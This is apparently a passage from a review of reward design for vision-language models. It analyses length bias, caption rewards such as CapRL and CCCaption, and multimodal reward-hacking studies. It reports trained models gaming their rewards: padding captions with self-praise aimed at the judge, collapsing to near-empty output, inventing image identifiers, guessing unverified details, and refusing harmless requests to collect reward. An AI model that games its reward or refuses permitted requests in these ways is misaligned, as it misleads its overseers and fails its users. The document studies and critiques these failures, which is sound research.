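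| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The gap between the two columns narrowed from 47.5 points to 37.0. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the new reward model still scored the longer one higher more than half the time, although its scores barely correlated with length overall. It may have rewarded something that tends to come with length, such as detail.

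A low overall correlation between length and score can also hide a preference for shorter or longer answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues tested a different published length correction on five text reward models. On a set of chat questions, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the four strongest models then favoured shorter answers when the question was the same. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers to the same question after the correction.

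Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared the trained policies at similar answer lengths, so a policy couldn't win just by writing more. Penalizing each token improved the scores GPT-4 gave at a given length, but using a separate length score improved them further. Eight students compared the two methods at three average lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens, and preferred the policies trained with the separate score each time. The results for LLaVA-RLHF and InternLM-XComposer2.5 would be easier to interpret if each model had been compared with and without its length limit at equal answer lengths.

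### When answers became too short

Length penalties are designed for training that makes answers longer. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) saw the opposite in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a variant of GRPO on about 21,000 questions, most of them mathematical. A program checked the answers where it could, and a reward model scored the open-ended ones. The accuracy reward rose during training while answers became steadily shorter, and many of the short ones were incomplete.

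To counter this, Gulhane and Indurthi penalise an answer only if it is wrong and shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. The penalty grows with the difference in length, up to a maximum. Suppose the policy writes two correct answers of 120 and 150 tokens and two wrong ones of 60 and 200. Only the 60-token answer loses points, because it is 60 tokens shorter than the shortest correct one. Sun and colleagues' length penalty for general questions would instead have favoured the 60-token answer over the rest.

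The penalty stabilised answer length, but its effect on accuracy was mixed:

| Benchmark | Without the length penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88 | 44.52 |
| MathVista | 67.40 | 68.00 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.92 | 24.08 |
| MMMU | 48.00 | 47.11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08 | 31.56 |

Two scores rose and three fell, and the average over all five stayed at about 43.1, so longer answers were evidently not more accurate in general. Gulhane and Indurthi emphasise the gains in mathematics, but the score on one of the three mathematics benchmarks fell.

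Whether answers drift longer or shorter seems to depend on the reward. Gulhane and Indurthi report that a reward model used alone tended to favor verbose explanations over correctness. A program that checks only the final result doesn't reward such explanations. Sun and colleagues' bonus for longer reasoning answers also suggests that one rule for length won't suit every kind of question.

### False claims in answers of the right length

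A limit on length removes true claims as well as false ones. If the share of false claims stays the same, cutting answers from 361 to 274 tokens removes about a quarter of both the true and the false claims.

A token charge also has no effect on the choice between two answers of equal length. Let the charge be α per token, and let L be the length of an answer. Under the optimal policy described earlier, the odds of writing answer A instead of answer B are the starting odds multiplied by

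e^([r(A) − r(B) − α(L_A − L_B)] / β).

If one caption says the ball on the beach is red and another says it is blue, their lengths are equal and the term with α disappears, so only the reward model's scores can favour the true caption. Other biases can also remain. When Zou and colleagues matched the lengths of answers, most of GPT-4o's informativeness bias persisted.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a length limit without a reward for accuracy. It uses three rewards to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write captions. The first, precision, is the share of a caption's claims that refer to something one could point to in the image and that a vision-language model can confirm. The second, coverage, is the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption includes. The third rewards clear, fluent writing, but only if the caption is between half and twice as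 long as the reference. This limit discourages both very long and very short captions.

They then removed one reward at a time. DCScore measures how correct and complete a caption is, while the CapArena score comes from comparisons between captions.

| Rewards used | DCScore | CapArena | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All three | 52.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
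| Without precision | 41.2 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without coverage | 51.8 | −19.3 | 152 |

Without the precision reward, DCScore fell by 10.8 points, to below its level before training, while the CapArena score fell by only 1.8 points and stayed far above its starting level. Caption length can't explain the drop in DCScore. The length limit was still in place, and the captions were shorter than with all three rewards, but the model trained without the coverage reward wrote slightly shorter ones and kept nearly all of its DCScore.

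## Caption training that drifted towards padding or near silence

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with the same algorithm, GRPO, but different sources of reward. With one judge the model padded its captions heavily, and with another it ended up writing almost nothing.

### Nearly identical instructions, opposite results

One judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, and the other was UnifiedReward, a reward model with the same number of parameters. Both had to rate captions from 1 to 5 for coverage of the image, detail and accuracy. Their instructions differed only in the format of the score, so the wording can't explain why the captions drifted in opposite directions under the two judges.

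With UnifiedReward as the reward model, captions became shorter on average throughout training, until the captioning model wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many captions from text-to-image datasets. Such captions are typically short and name only the main objects, and they believe training on them led UnifiedReward to score short captions higher. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by retraining the reward model without those captions.

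A judge's preference for short captions also doesn't fully explain a preference for an empty one. GRPO may be part of the reason, because it divides differences in score by their spread. If four captions score 4, 4, 4 and 5, the best one is 1.73 above average after that division and the others are 0.58 below. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give the same result. A slight preference can therefore affect training as much as a strong one, and it can still favour the shortest caption when all the captions in a group are short.

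A judge that deducts points for errors can also push a model towards saying very little. When *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained captioning models on a single overall score, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions left out many more facts, especially when the scorer had no reference caption.

The Qwen judge favored wordy captions, so the policy learned to write long passages that had little to do with the image. Xing and colleagues don't trace this preference to training data. Like LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, the judge probably misread images in many of the same ways as the policy.

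### Two descriptions of one bar chart

Xing and colleagues print what both models wrote about a chart from the Pew Research Center. The chart shows the share of Republicans and Republican-leaning Americans who said "fights for what I believe in" describes Donald Trump, by age, education and ideology.

The model trained with UnifiedReward wrote one paragraph of about 160 words. The paragraph gives the title, lists the categories and includes a few figures, but leaves out most of the data. It is much longer than ":description", so the sample probably comes from an earlier point in training.

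The model trained with the Qwen judge wrote a caption of roughly 800 words. Many of the caption's figures are right, but it gives 51% for people aged 50 to 64, when the chart shows 92%. It also reverses the trend by education. In the chart, 89% of people with at most a high school education described Trump this way, compared with 80% of postgraduates.

The last 300 words or so contain no information about the chart, only praise for the description as comprehensive, factual and "an excellent example" of how to describe an image, and a claim that a text-only model could answer questions from it. Xing and colleagues see this as reward hacking. A judge that has to rate how comprehensive a caption is may accept the caption's own claim to be comprehensive.

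### A score from multiple-choice questions

CapRL replaces the judge's opinion with a test of whether a caption is useful to a reader who can't see the image. The reader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. If a caption mentions a red ball on the beach, the reader can say what colour the ball is. The reward for a caption c is the reader's accuracy:

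R(c) = (1/N) × the sum, over N sampled questions, of 1 if the reader answers correctly from c and 0 if not.

The same question can come up more than once, with its options in a new order each time because the reader tends to favour certain positions. The reader's instructions forbid outside knowledge, and their examples include an option for questions that can't be answered from the caption. In one example, the caption mentions a British flag without giving its colours. The question asks for the colours, and the expected reply is that they aren't in the caption.

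A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions for each image. Some of these can be answered without the image, such as "What colour is the grass on the football pitch?" They would reward any caption, however poor. To remove them, Xing and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer each question with and without the image. In its simplest form, the rule is to keep a question if

answer with the image = correct answer, and answer without the image ≠ correct answer.

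They sampled four responses to each question and kept the question if accuracy was high with the image and low without it. About 75,000 images had at least one question left after this step.

A model trained on 20,000 examples with rejected questions scored 1.1 points lower on average than one trained on 20,000 examples with accepted questions. The researchers suggest that the difference is small because the filter is strict and many rejected questions gave away little about their answers. The filter also removes questions that the 3-billion-parameter model can't answer even with the image, so captions may get no credit for fine details that only a stronger model can detect.

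Training with a single question per image was enough to raise the average on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions raised it only to 48.5. The policy writes its caption without knowing the question, so it does best by including anything someone might ask about.

### Padded captions that beat the untrained model

Xing and colleagues compared the trained models using Prism, a framework in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from each model's captions. The average below covers eleven benchmarks, four of which also appear separately: ChartQA (charts), InfoVQA (infographics), MMStar (general perception) and We-Math (mathematics).

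| Reward used in training | Average | ChartQA | InfoVQA | MMStar | We-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.9 | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 38.4 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen judge | 42.5 | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 54.3 |
| CapRL | 48.3 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 60.1 |

CapRL brought the small model level with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which also averaged 48.3.

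The padded captions still beat the untrained model's by 2.6 points, with the largest gains on charts and infographics. They probably included more of the figures, and the text-only reader could ignore what it didn't need, whereas a person would have to read all 800 words. Prism doesn't penalise length, or false claims that leave the answers unchanged, so its scores measure how much usable information a caption contains rather than its overall quality.

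The model trained with UnifiedReward lost 10.7 points on ChartQA but gained 3.8 on We-Math. The reader may be able to answer some of the mathematics questions with little help from a caption. Testing the reader without captions would show how much of the 38.4 average comes from them.

The evaluation also closely resembles CapRL's reward. In both, a text-only model answers questions from a caption, and the model used in the evaluation is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. Unlike the judge-trained models, CapRL was trained for this kind of test, so its 5.8-point lead over the model trained with the Qwen judge may overstate how much better its captions are.

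A more independent test used captions as training data for new vision-language models. Replacing the captions in ShareGPT4V, an existing dataset, with CapRL's captions for the same images raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7. The same change to another dataset, DenseFusion, raised it from 57.1 to 59.9. CapRL's captions were evidently useful for training, but Xing and colleagues didn't repeat this test with captions from the judge-trained models.

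They conclude that vision-language judges are "fundamentally unreliable" as a source of reward. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two small judges with one short set of instructions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and compares the two kinds of reward again, using Qwen3-VL-4B. Reward from a judge raised the average on video benchmarks from 41.2 to 44.7, and reward from question answering raised it to 47.5. The gain from the judge was therefore more than half as large, even on a test that favours question answering.

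Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, had more success with a judge that compares each caption with a reference caption and uses the image to settle disagreements. The judge also marks down self-assessment in a caption, such as a claim to have described every element, so it would have penalised the last 300 words about the Pew chart. Training with this judge raised Qwen3-VL-8B's factuality score from 76.3 to 86.4 and its coverage score from 71.3 to 74.2.

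### False details that no question covers

CapRL's reward penalises a false detail only if it makes the reader get a question wrong. If the questions about the beach photograph concern the dog and the ball, the man in the blue jacket doesn't lower the score. He would lower it only if a question were about, say, the number of people in the picture.

The reward even encourages guessing. Suppose the model can't tell whether the ball is red or orange. If the caption doesn't mention the colour, the reader can't answer a question about it and scores 0. If the caption says "red" and is wrong, the reader also scores 0, but if it is right, the reader scores 1. Let q be the chance that a question concerns the colour and p the chance that the guess is right. Adding the guess then changes the expected score by

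q × p,

which is never negative. Exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers encourage guessing for the same reason.

A formula from *VCap* gives a rough idea of how often false details would escape. Suppose an image has N facts that a caption could get wrong and the questions cover m of them at random. The chance that e false details all fall outside the questions is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with e factors in all.

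If a caption contains 50 facts, three of them false, and five questions each test a different fact at random, there is a 72% chance that none of the false details is checked. Lu and colleagues devised the formula behind this figure for their own reward, which uses the facts in a reference caption instead of questions. If the reference covers 20 of the 50 facts, the chance falls to 21%, so their method makes missing every false detail less likely but still possible.

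Whoever writes the questions will tend to ask about prominent things, such as a dog or a ball, so the questions aren't really random. A policy trained on them may become more accurate about those things while inventing more background details.

### CCCaption's check on each claim

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also complain in *CCCaption* that reinforcement learning has brought "overly verbose descriptions, and severe hallucinations" to captioning. In a training run they plot, the reward kept rising while the captions' correctness dropped markedly in the later stages. They think the model learned to answer the questions while inventing details that the questions didn't cover.

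Their remedy is to add a reward for correctness. A model breaks the caption into separate claims, at most five, and a judge gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how well the image supports it. The correctness reward is the average of these scores. The completeness reward is the share of questions that a reader can answer from the caption, as in CapRL, but four different models write the questions, with about ten per image. The total is

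R = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness, with α = 0.05.

Correctness gets 95% of the weight. Tang and colleagues choose a low α because hallucinations are sparse. Presumably most captions get similar correctness scores, so the differences between them need a large weight to have any effect.

Under the correctness reward, guessing is no longer free. If a caption makes n claims and a share s of them is true, adding a claim that is true with probability p changes the expected share by

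(p − s) / (n + 1).

If a caption makes nine claims that are each 90% likely to be true on average, adding a guess that is 60% likely to be true lowers the expected share of true claims from 90% to 87%. The model gains only from adding claims more reliable than its average. This assumes that the judge can tell which claims are true, but the judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model that the training starts from.

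To test how the two rewards work separately, Tang and colleagues trained with each one alone. These are the results on images from OCRBench, which tests the reading of text:

| Rewards used | Questions answered from the caption | Claims judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

With only the correctness reward, the model's captions became slightly more accurate and much less informative, a mild drift towards silence. With only the completeness reward, the model oddly got worse at what that reward measured. On ChartQA, however, the completeness reward alone improved both scores, raising correctness from 64.5 to 65.8. So in this experiment, rewarding answers to questions didn't consistently make captions less accurate.

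### Three times the length, and about three times the errors

Tang and colleagues also tested the published CapRL model. Across nine datasets, the average share of incorrect claims was 33.1%, compared with 32.2% for the untrained model. They call this a significant increase in hallucination, but it is less than one percentage point, and their own method improved on its starting model by only 0.4 points.

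Yang and colleagues report a change in the other direction for what is evidently the same model, since its Prism scores are identical. On a different benchmark, factuality rose from 79.3 to 80.5, so the share of incorrect claims fell from about 20.7% to 19.5%. Coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. Together, the two studies suggest that CapRL barely changes the share of false claims.

CapRL training greatly increases the number of claims in a caption. Ye and colleagues found that the published CapRL model's captions averaged 403 tokens, against 131 for the untrained model's. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, Tang and colleagues' error rates imply that a CapRL caption contains about 3.2 times as many false claims as one from the untrained model, and Yang and colleagues' rates imply 2.9 times as many. The true increase may be smaller, because some of the extra text is repetition.

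In one of Xing and colleagues' own examples, CapRL captions an image of a couple on a bench with about 500 words under eleven headings. Two of the headings cover a Union Jack that the caption has already mentioned under another. The caption also calls the woman's dress emerald green in one place and greenish-blue in another. A reward that counts only correct answers does not penalize this kind of repetition.

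Judges' ratings of such captions depend on how the test is set up. Ye and colleagues found that CapRL raised the score on CaptionQA, a question-answering test, from 70.0 to 82.6, but lowered the CapArena score from −34.0 to −50.6. They argue that training for usefulness alone can produce noisy, overlong captions. Tang and colleagues, who used Qwen3-VL-32B as the CapArena judge, found that the same CapRL model raised the CapArena score from −6.9 to 17.6. The two studies may have differed in more than the judge, but a disagreement this large makes a single CapArena score weak evidence about long captions.

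### Re³Cap's corrections from similar images

*Re³Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the model correct its caption before the reward is calculated. For each training image, the method looks up the three most similar images in a large captioned collection and the three captions most similar to the one the model wrote. From each set, it keeps only sentences that closely resemble at least two others, on the assumption that what several descriptions share is likely to be right.

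The method then compares the two sets. Content found only in the descriptions of similar images is probably missing from the model's caption, while content found only in the similar captions is probably a hallucination. The model receives a list of what to keep, add and remove, and rewrites its caption. The reward function scores the new version, and training teaches the model to write such a caption from the image alone.

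Jia and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO under the same reward. In one experiment with Qwen2-VL-7B, the score for objects, which combines precision and coverage, rose from 75.8 to 78.2. Accuracy on questions about how objects relate to each other rose from 38.7 to 44.2. They didn't compare it with CapRL or report caption lengths or hallucination rates. They also didn't test removal without addition, so the improvement could come mostly from added content.

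Similar images don't reliably show what a particular image contains. If the three photographs most like the beach scene all show a dog with its owner, the method will treat the owner as an omission and direct the model to add him. The model would then be inventing a plausible detail, like the fishing poles in POVID. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the size and quality of the collection.

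### Video captions and longer answers still

CapRL++ shows that the question-answering reward, which its designers introduced to avoid the biases of judges, can also lead to padding. When Yang and colleagues trained a model without a length limit, its captions kept growing to cover more possible questions, and more than 30% were cut off for length. Many contained a lot of redundant text.

They therefore added a term for length, which gives full marks up to 2,048 tokens and then falls to zero at 3,072. Captions became shorter, with comparable results on several video benchmarks. The limit is still generous, since 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 words and most of the training clips last less than 30 seconds. Another term rewards timestamps that are valid and in chronological order.

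The questions also changed. Some are about what is in the video, as with images, and others are about when something happens, such as when a man first opens a blue door. Training starts with images so that the model learns to describe a static scene before it moves on to video.

Yang and colleagues had a language model compare the captions with reference captions to measure how complete and accurate they were. Recall is how much of the reference a caption covers, and precision here is the share of the caption's claims that pass the comparison.

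| Test | Recall before training | After | Precision before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The trained model covered much more of each video, but a larger share of its claims failed the comparison. On the CaReBench test of objects, it made about 0.25 rejected claims for every accepted one before training and 0.42 afterwards. If accepted claims grew in line with recall, rejected claims roughly tripled.

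Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to correct details that are missing from the references. The second explanation is reasonable, because the captions are much denser than before. But the researchers had already relaxed the comparison to accept visually plausible details that were missing from the original references. That avoids penalising captions for correct additions, but it could also let through invented ones, such as a man in a blue jacket on a beach.

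## Rewards for visual evidence and the checkers behind them

Question-answering rewards miss any false detail that no question covers. A more direct reward gives an answer points for its visual evidence, meaning what it says the image shows. A checker then has to assess that evidence thousands of times during training, and checkers that use little compute are crude. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on several rewards, and used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge whether the answers had really improved.

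In the main task, a user sends an image with a request. The model should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. Each model trained first on example responses and then with GRPO. The test on clear cases has 320 requests, 239 harmless and 81 risky.

### Three rewards for one task

The first reward depends only on the form of a response. A program searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and combines the result with a label that marks the request as harmless or risky. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. Answering a harmless request earns 1.5 points and refusing it loses 1.5. An irrelevant reply to a harmless request therefore earns as much as a helpful one of the same length.

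The policy doesn't receive the label and has to guess. If p is the chance that a request is risky, refusing instead of answering changes the expected reward by

6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3,

which is positive once p exceeds one third. All the rewards for this task also deduct 0.01 points per word. If a refusal is 100 words shorter than an answer, it saves a point, and the break-even chance drops to 22%. A policy can therefore gain by refusing requests that are probably harmless.

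The second reward also compares the response with a reference written by another large Qwen model. It adds 3 × √s points, where s is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, so a response containing a quarter of those words earns 1.5 points. The points for refusing or answering carry less weight than before. A needless refusal shares few words with a helpful reference, so it misses most of the word-overlap points. This reward still doesn't use the image.

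The third reward adds visual evidence. The model that wrote the references also listed what is visible in each training image, in about 19 short phrases. The reward then adds

0.75 × √(share of the list that the response mentions) − 1.6 × (share of the response's content words found in neither the list nor the reference).

### The keyword check did slightly worse than no check

Yao and colleagues define the reward hacking rate as the share of a trained model's responses that the judge labels as hacking. The judge receives the image, the request, the label and the reference. Its instructions count a response as hacking if it ignores the request, refuses needlessly, shrinks to a stock refusal, or is so cautious that it doesn't help. These are the rates on clear cases, in per cent:

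| Model size | Form only | Reference added | Visual evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Adding the reference helped a great deal, but adding the keyword check for visual evidence reversed a little of that gain at all four model sizes. For the smallest model, the difference was 2.2 points, or only about seven responses. The difference was larger when the researchers added ambiguous requests to training and testing. The smallest model's rate was then 30.6% with the reference alone and 36.7% with the visual evidence check added, a difference of about 31 responses out of 512.

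A keyword check is easy to satisfy because it ignores how the words relate to each other. Suppose the list for the beach photograph contains "brown dog", "red ball", "sand" and "sea". "A red dog beside a brown ball" uses the same words as the correct description and earns the same points. A policy could also guess "sand" and "sea" from a request that mentions a beach, or add them to an unhelpful reply. Because of the square root, mentioning a quarter of the list earns half the available points.

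The check has some use, since it would penalise a mention of the man in the blue jacket, who is on neither list. But it would also penalise a true detail missing from the list, such as the telephone number on the dog's collar.

Yao and colleagues attribute the higher rates to responses that mention objects without using them. This is reasonable, but the judge's instructions for labelling hacking don't cover invented visual details, so the rates don't measure whether the keyword check led to more hallucination. The extra failures may not be refusals either, because a stock refusal of a harmless request would lose nearly all of the 1.6 points. Its words are in neither the list nor a helpful reference. Counting refusals, generic answers and lists of objects separately would show which increased.

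This experiment is evidence about how good a visual check has to be and how training can push a model towards generic replies. It cannot show a learned preference for long or fluent prose, because its rewards are hand-written formulas that each deduct points for length, and the main failure is needless refusal.

### Whether training caused the failures

A model may have refused too often even before reinforcement learning, so Yao and colleagues define a newly rewarded failure rate to separate old failures from new ones. The rate is the share of new responses that the judge labels as hacking, counting only cases where the training reward scores the new response above the one the model gave before reinforcement learning.

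This rate was higher than the overall hacking rate for the 2-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, both with the form-only reward and with the reference added. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures. But the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure. If a model used to refuse a harmless request in 40 words and now refuses it in 8, its form-only reward rises by 0.32 points, so an old failure counts as newly rewarded.

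Direct comparisons, in which the judge also scored the old and new responses to each request from 0 to 10, are better evidence. With the form-only reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's average fell by 0.98 points, so training did make its responses worse by the judge's scores.

### What larger models changed

Larger models hacked every reward less, but with the form-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score still fell by 0.64 points, and 54.9% of its responses were worse than before.

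With the reference added, the average score rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. Many individual responses still got worse, with the share at 40.0% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26.4% for the 32-billion one. Results did not improve steadily with size, since the 8-billion model gained almost nothing on average and 41.7% of its responses got worse.

The judge's scores may overstate the benefit of adding the reference. The judge sees a reference response when it scores, and the second reward trains the policy to use the words of such references. The policy, the judge and the model that wrote the references are also all Qwen models, and judges can favour the writing of related models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may reflect the judge's biases, but they used the judge in place of large-scale human annotation, so the size of any bias is unknown.

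The training algorithm also affects how often models exploit a flawed reward. In a separate stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost at least 1, whatever the request. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO for models of up to 8 billion parameters, and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The researchers think GRPO was more resistant because it rescales the scores within each group, which weakens an extreme reward. The same rescaling can also magnify a slight preference, which may have happened when CapRL's comparison model drifted towards empty captions.

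### A model judge checks the evidence on charts

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a model judge. It checks the response against the image and rates the main claims as grounded (+1 point), partly grounded (+0.25) or not grounded (−1). Under its instructions, a stock refusal that merely lists objects in the image counts as not grounded, which closes the loophole in the keyword check.

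Adding this judge lowered the smallest model's hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that visual evidence helps when the checker is reliable and does harm when it isn't. This is plausible, but they used the keyword check on the safety task and the model judge on charts, so the difference could come from the task rather than the checker. Testing both checkers on both tasks would separate the two explanations.

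Another weakness of the chart result is that Qwen3-VL-235B was both the checker during training and the judge afterwards. A policy that had learned to satisfy this model would get a lower hacking rate even if its reading of charts hadn't improved. A different model or human judges would give a more independent result.

A second chart experiment rewarded only the correct format. The reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. The rise in reward depends on how low it was at the start, so a better comparison is the accuracy gained per unit of reward, which was 0.172 for the format reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 for rewards that took the correct answer into account. The judge's ratings fell during training with the format reward, even though accuracy rose slightly.

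### When an exact rule works better than a judge

Model judges aren't always the better checkers. In *VIG-RL*, Yu, Guang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for real photographs and diagrams and insert them into its answers using identifiers. When the reward came from a model judge and a format check, the text scored 80.5 for quality, but the trained model invented the identifiers. Its score for choosing the right images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 24.1 before training to 0.

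The researchers then had the judge rate only the text and added exact checks of which images the model found and inserted. The image score rose to 84.2. When the judge rated the whole answer instead, with the exact checks still in place, the score fell to 70.4. This is closer than the safety experiment to a case of fluent prose outweighing visual evidence. However, the exact checks only compare image identifiers with a correct list, and most statements about a photograph are harder to check.

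An exact rule can also reward saying less. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) describes training a model with CHAIR, a measure that counts mentions of objects missing from the image. The model learned to name fewer objects, and the share of the image's objects that its captions mentioned fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. The remedy was to reward coverage as well as precision.

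### How the judge does the checking

Even with the same judge, the way it checks captions affects the model being trained. With the same starting model, images and training algorithm, *ClaimDiff-RL* compared an overall score with a method in which the judge lists the differences between a caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image. The model averaged 69.5 on a separate captioning benchmark before reinforcement learning. Its average fell to 67.9 after training with an overall score from a judge that saw the reference, but rose to 71.5 with the version of claim-by-claim checking that compares the caption's errors with the reference's.

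Three experts audited about 300 of the judge's labels for individual claims and found 87% of them correct. But the judge relied heavily on a reference. In the same captions, it found an average of 1.52 hallucinations with a human-written reference and 0.97 without one. Some of the extra ones may have been false alarms, but a judge with only the image probably overlooks many errors. For training, *ClaimDiff-RL* used references written by the judge model, which may share its blind spots.

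Yao and colleagues also recommend a method that avoids judging free text. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, found that ordinary GRPO reduced a model's reasoning errors on geometry problems but left its misreadings of the images almost unchanged. They therefore had GPT-4.1 write short questions that a program can mark, about the visual facts each problem depends on, such as a count or a label. If the model gets every question wrong in all five attempts, training skips the main problem. Otherwise, its accuracy on the questions affects how much it learns from the problem, and it earns a separate reward for its answers.

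A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2 over six mathematics and logic benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 47.9 with this method. Using more questions, based on a detailed description of the image, gave only 45.5, so a few questions about what the problem requires were more useful than broad coverage. The test for skipping a problem is very loose, since one correct answer in five attempts is enough to pass. The model also answers the visual questions separately from the main problem, so an invented detail in its explanation doesn't affect the check.

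Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, instead check what the policy writes about the image while solving the problem. As in CapRL, the policy earns a reward if a text-only model can answer correctly from these descriptions, so a false detail that doesn't change the answer doesn't lower the reward. Descriptions longer than a set limit, such as 800 tokens, incur a penalty, which discourages padding.
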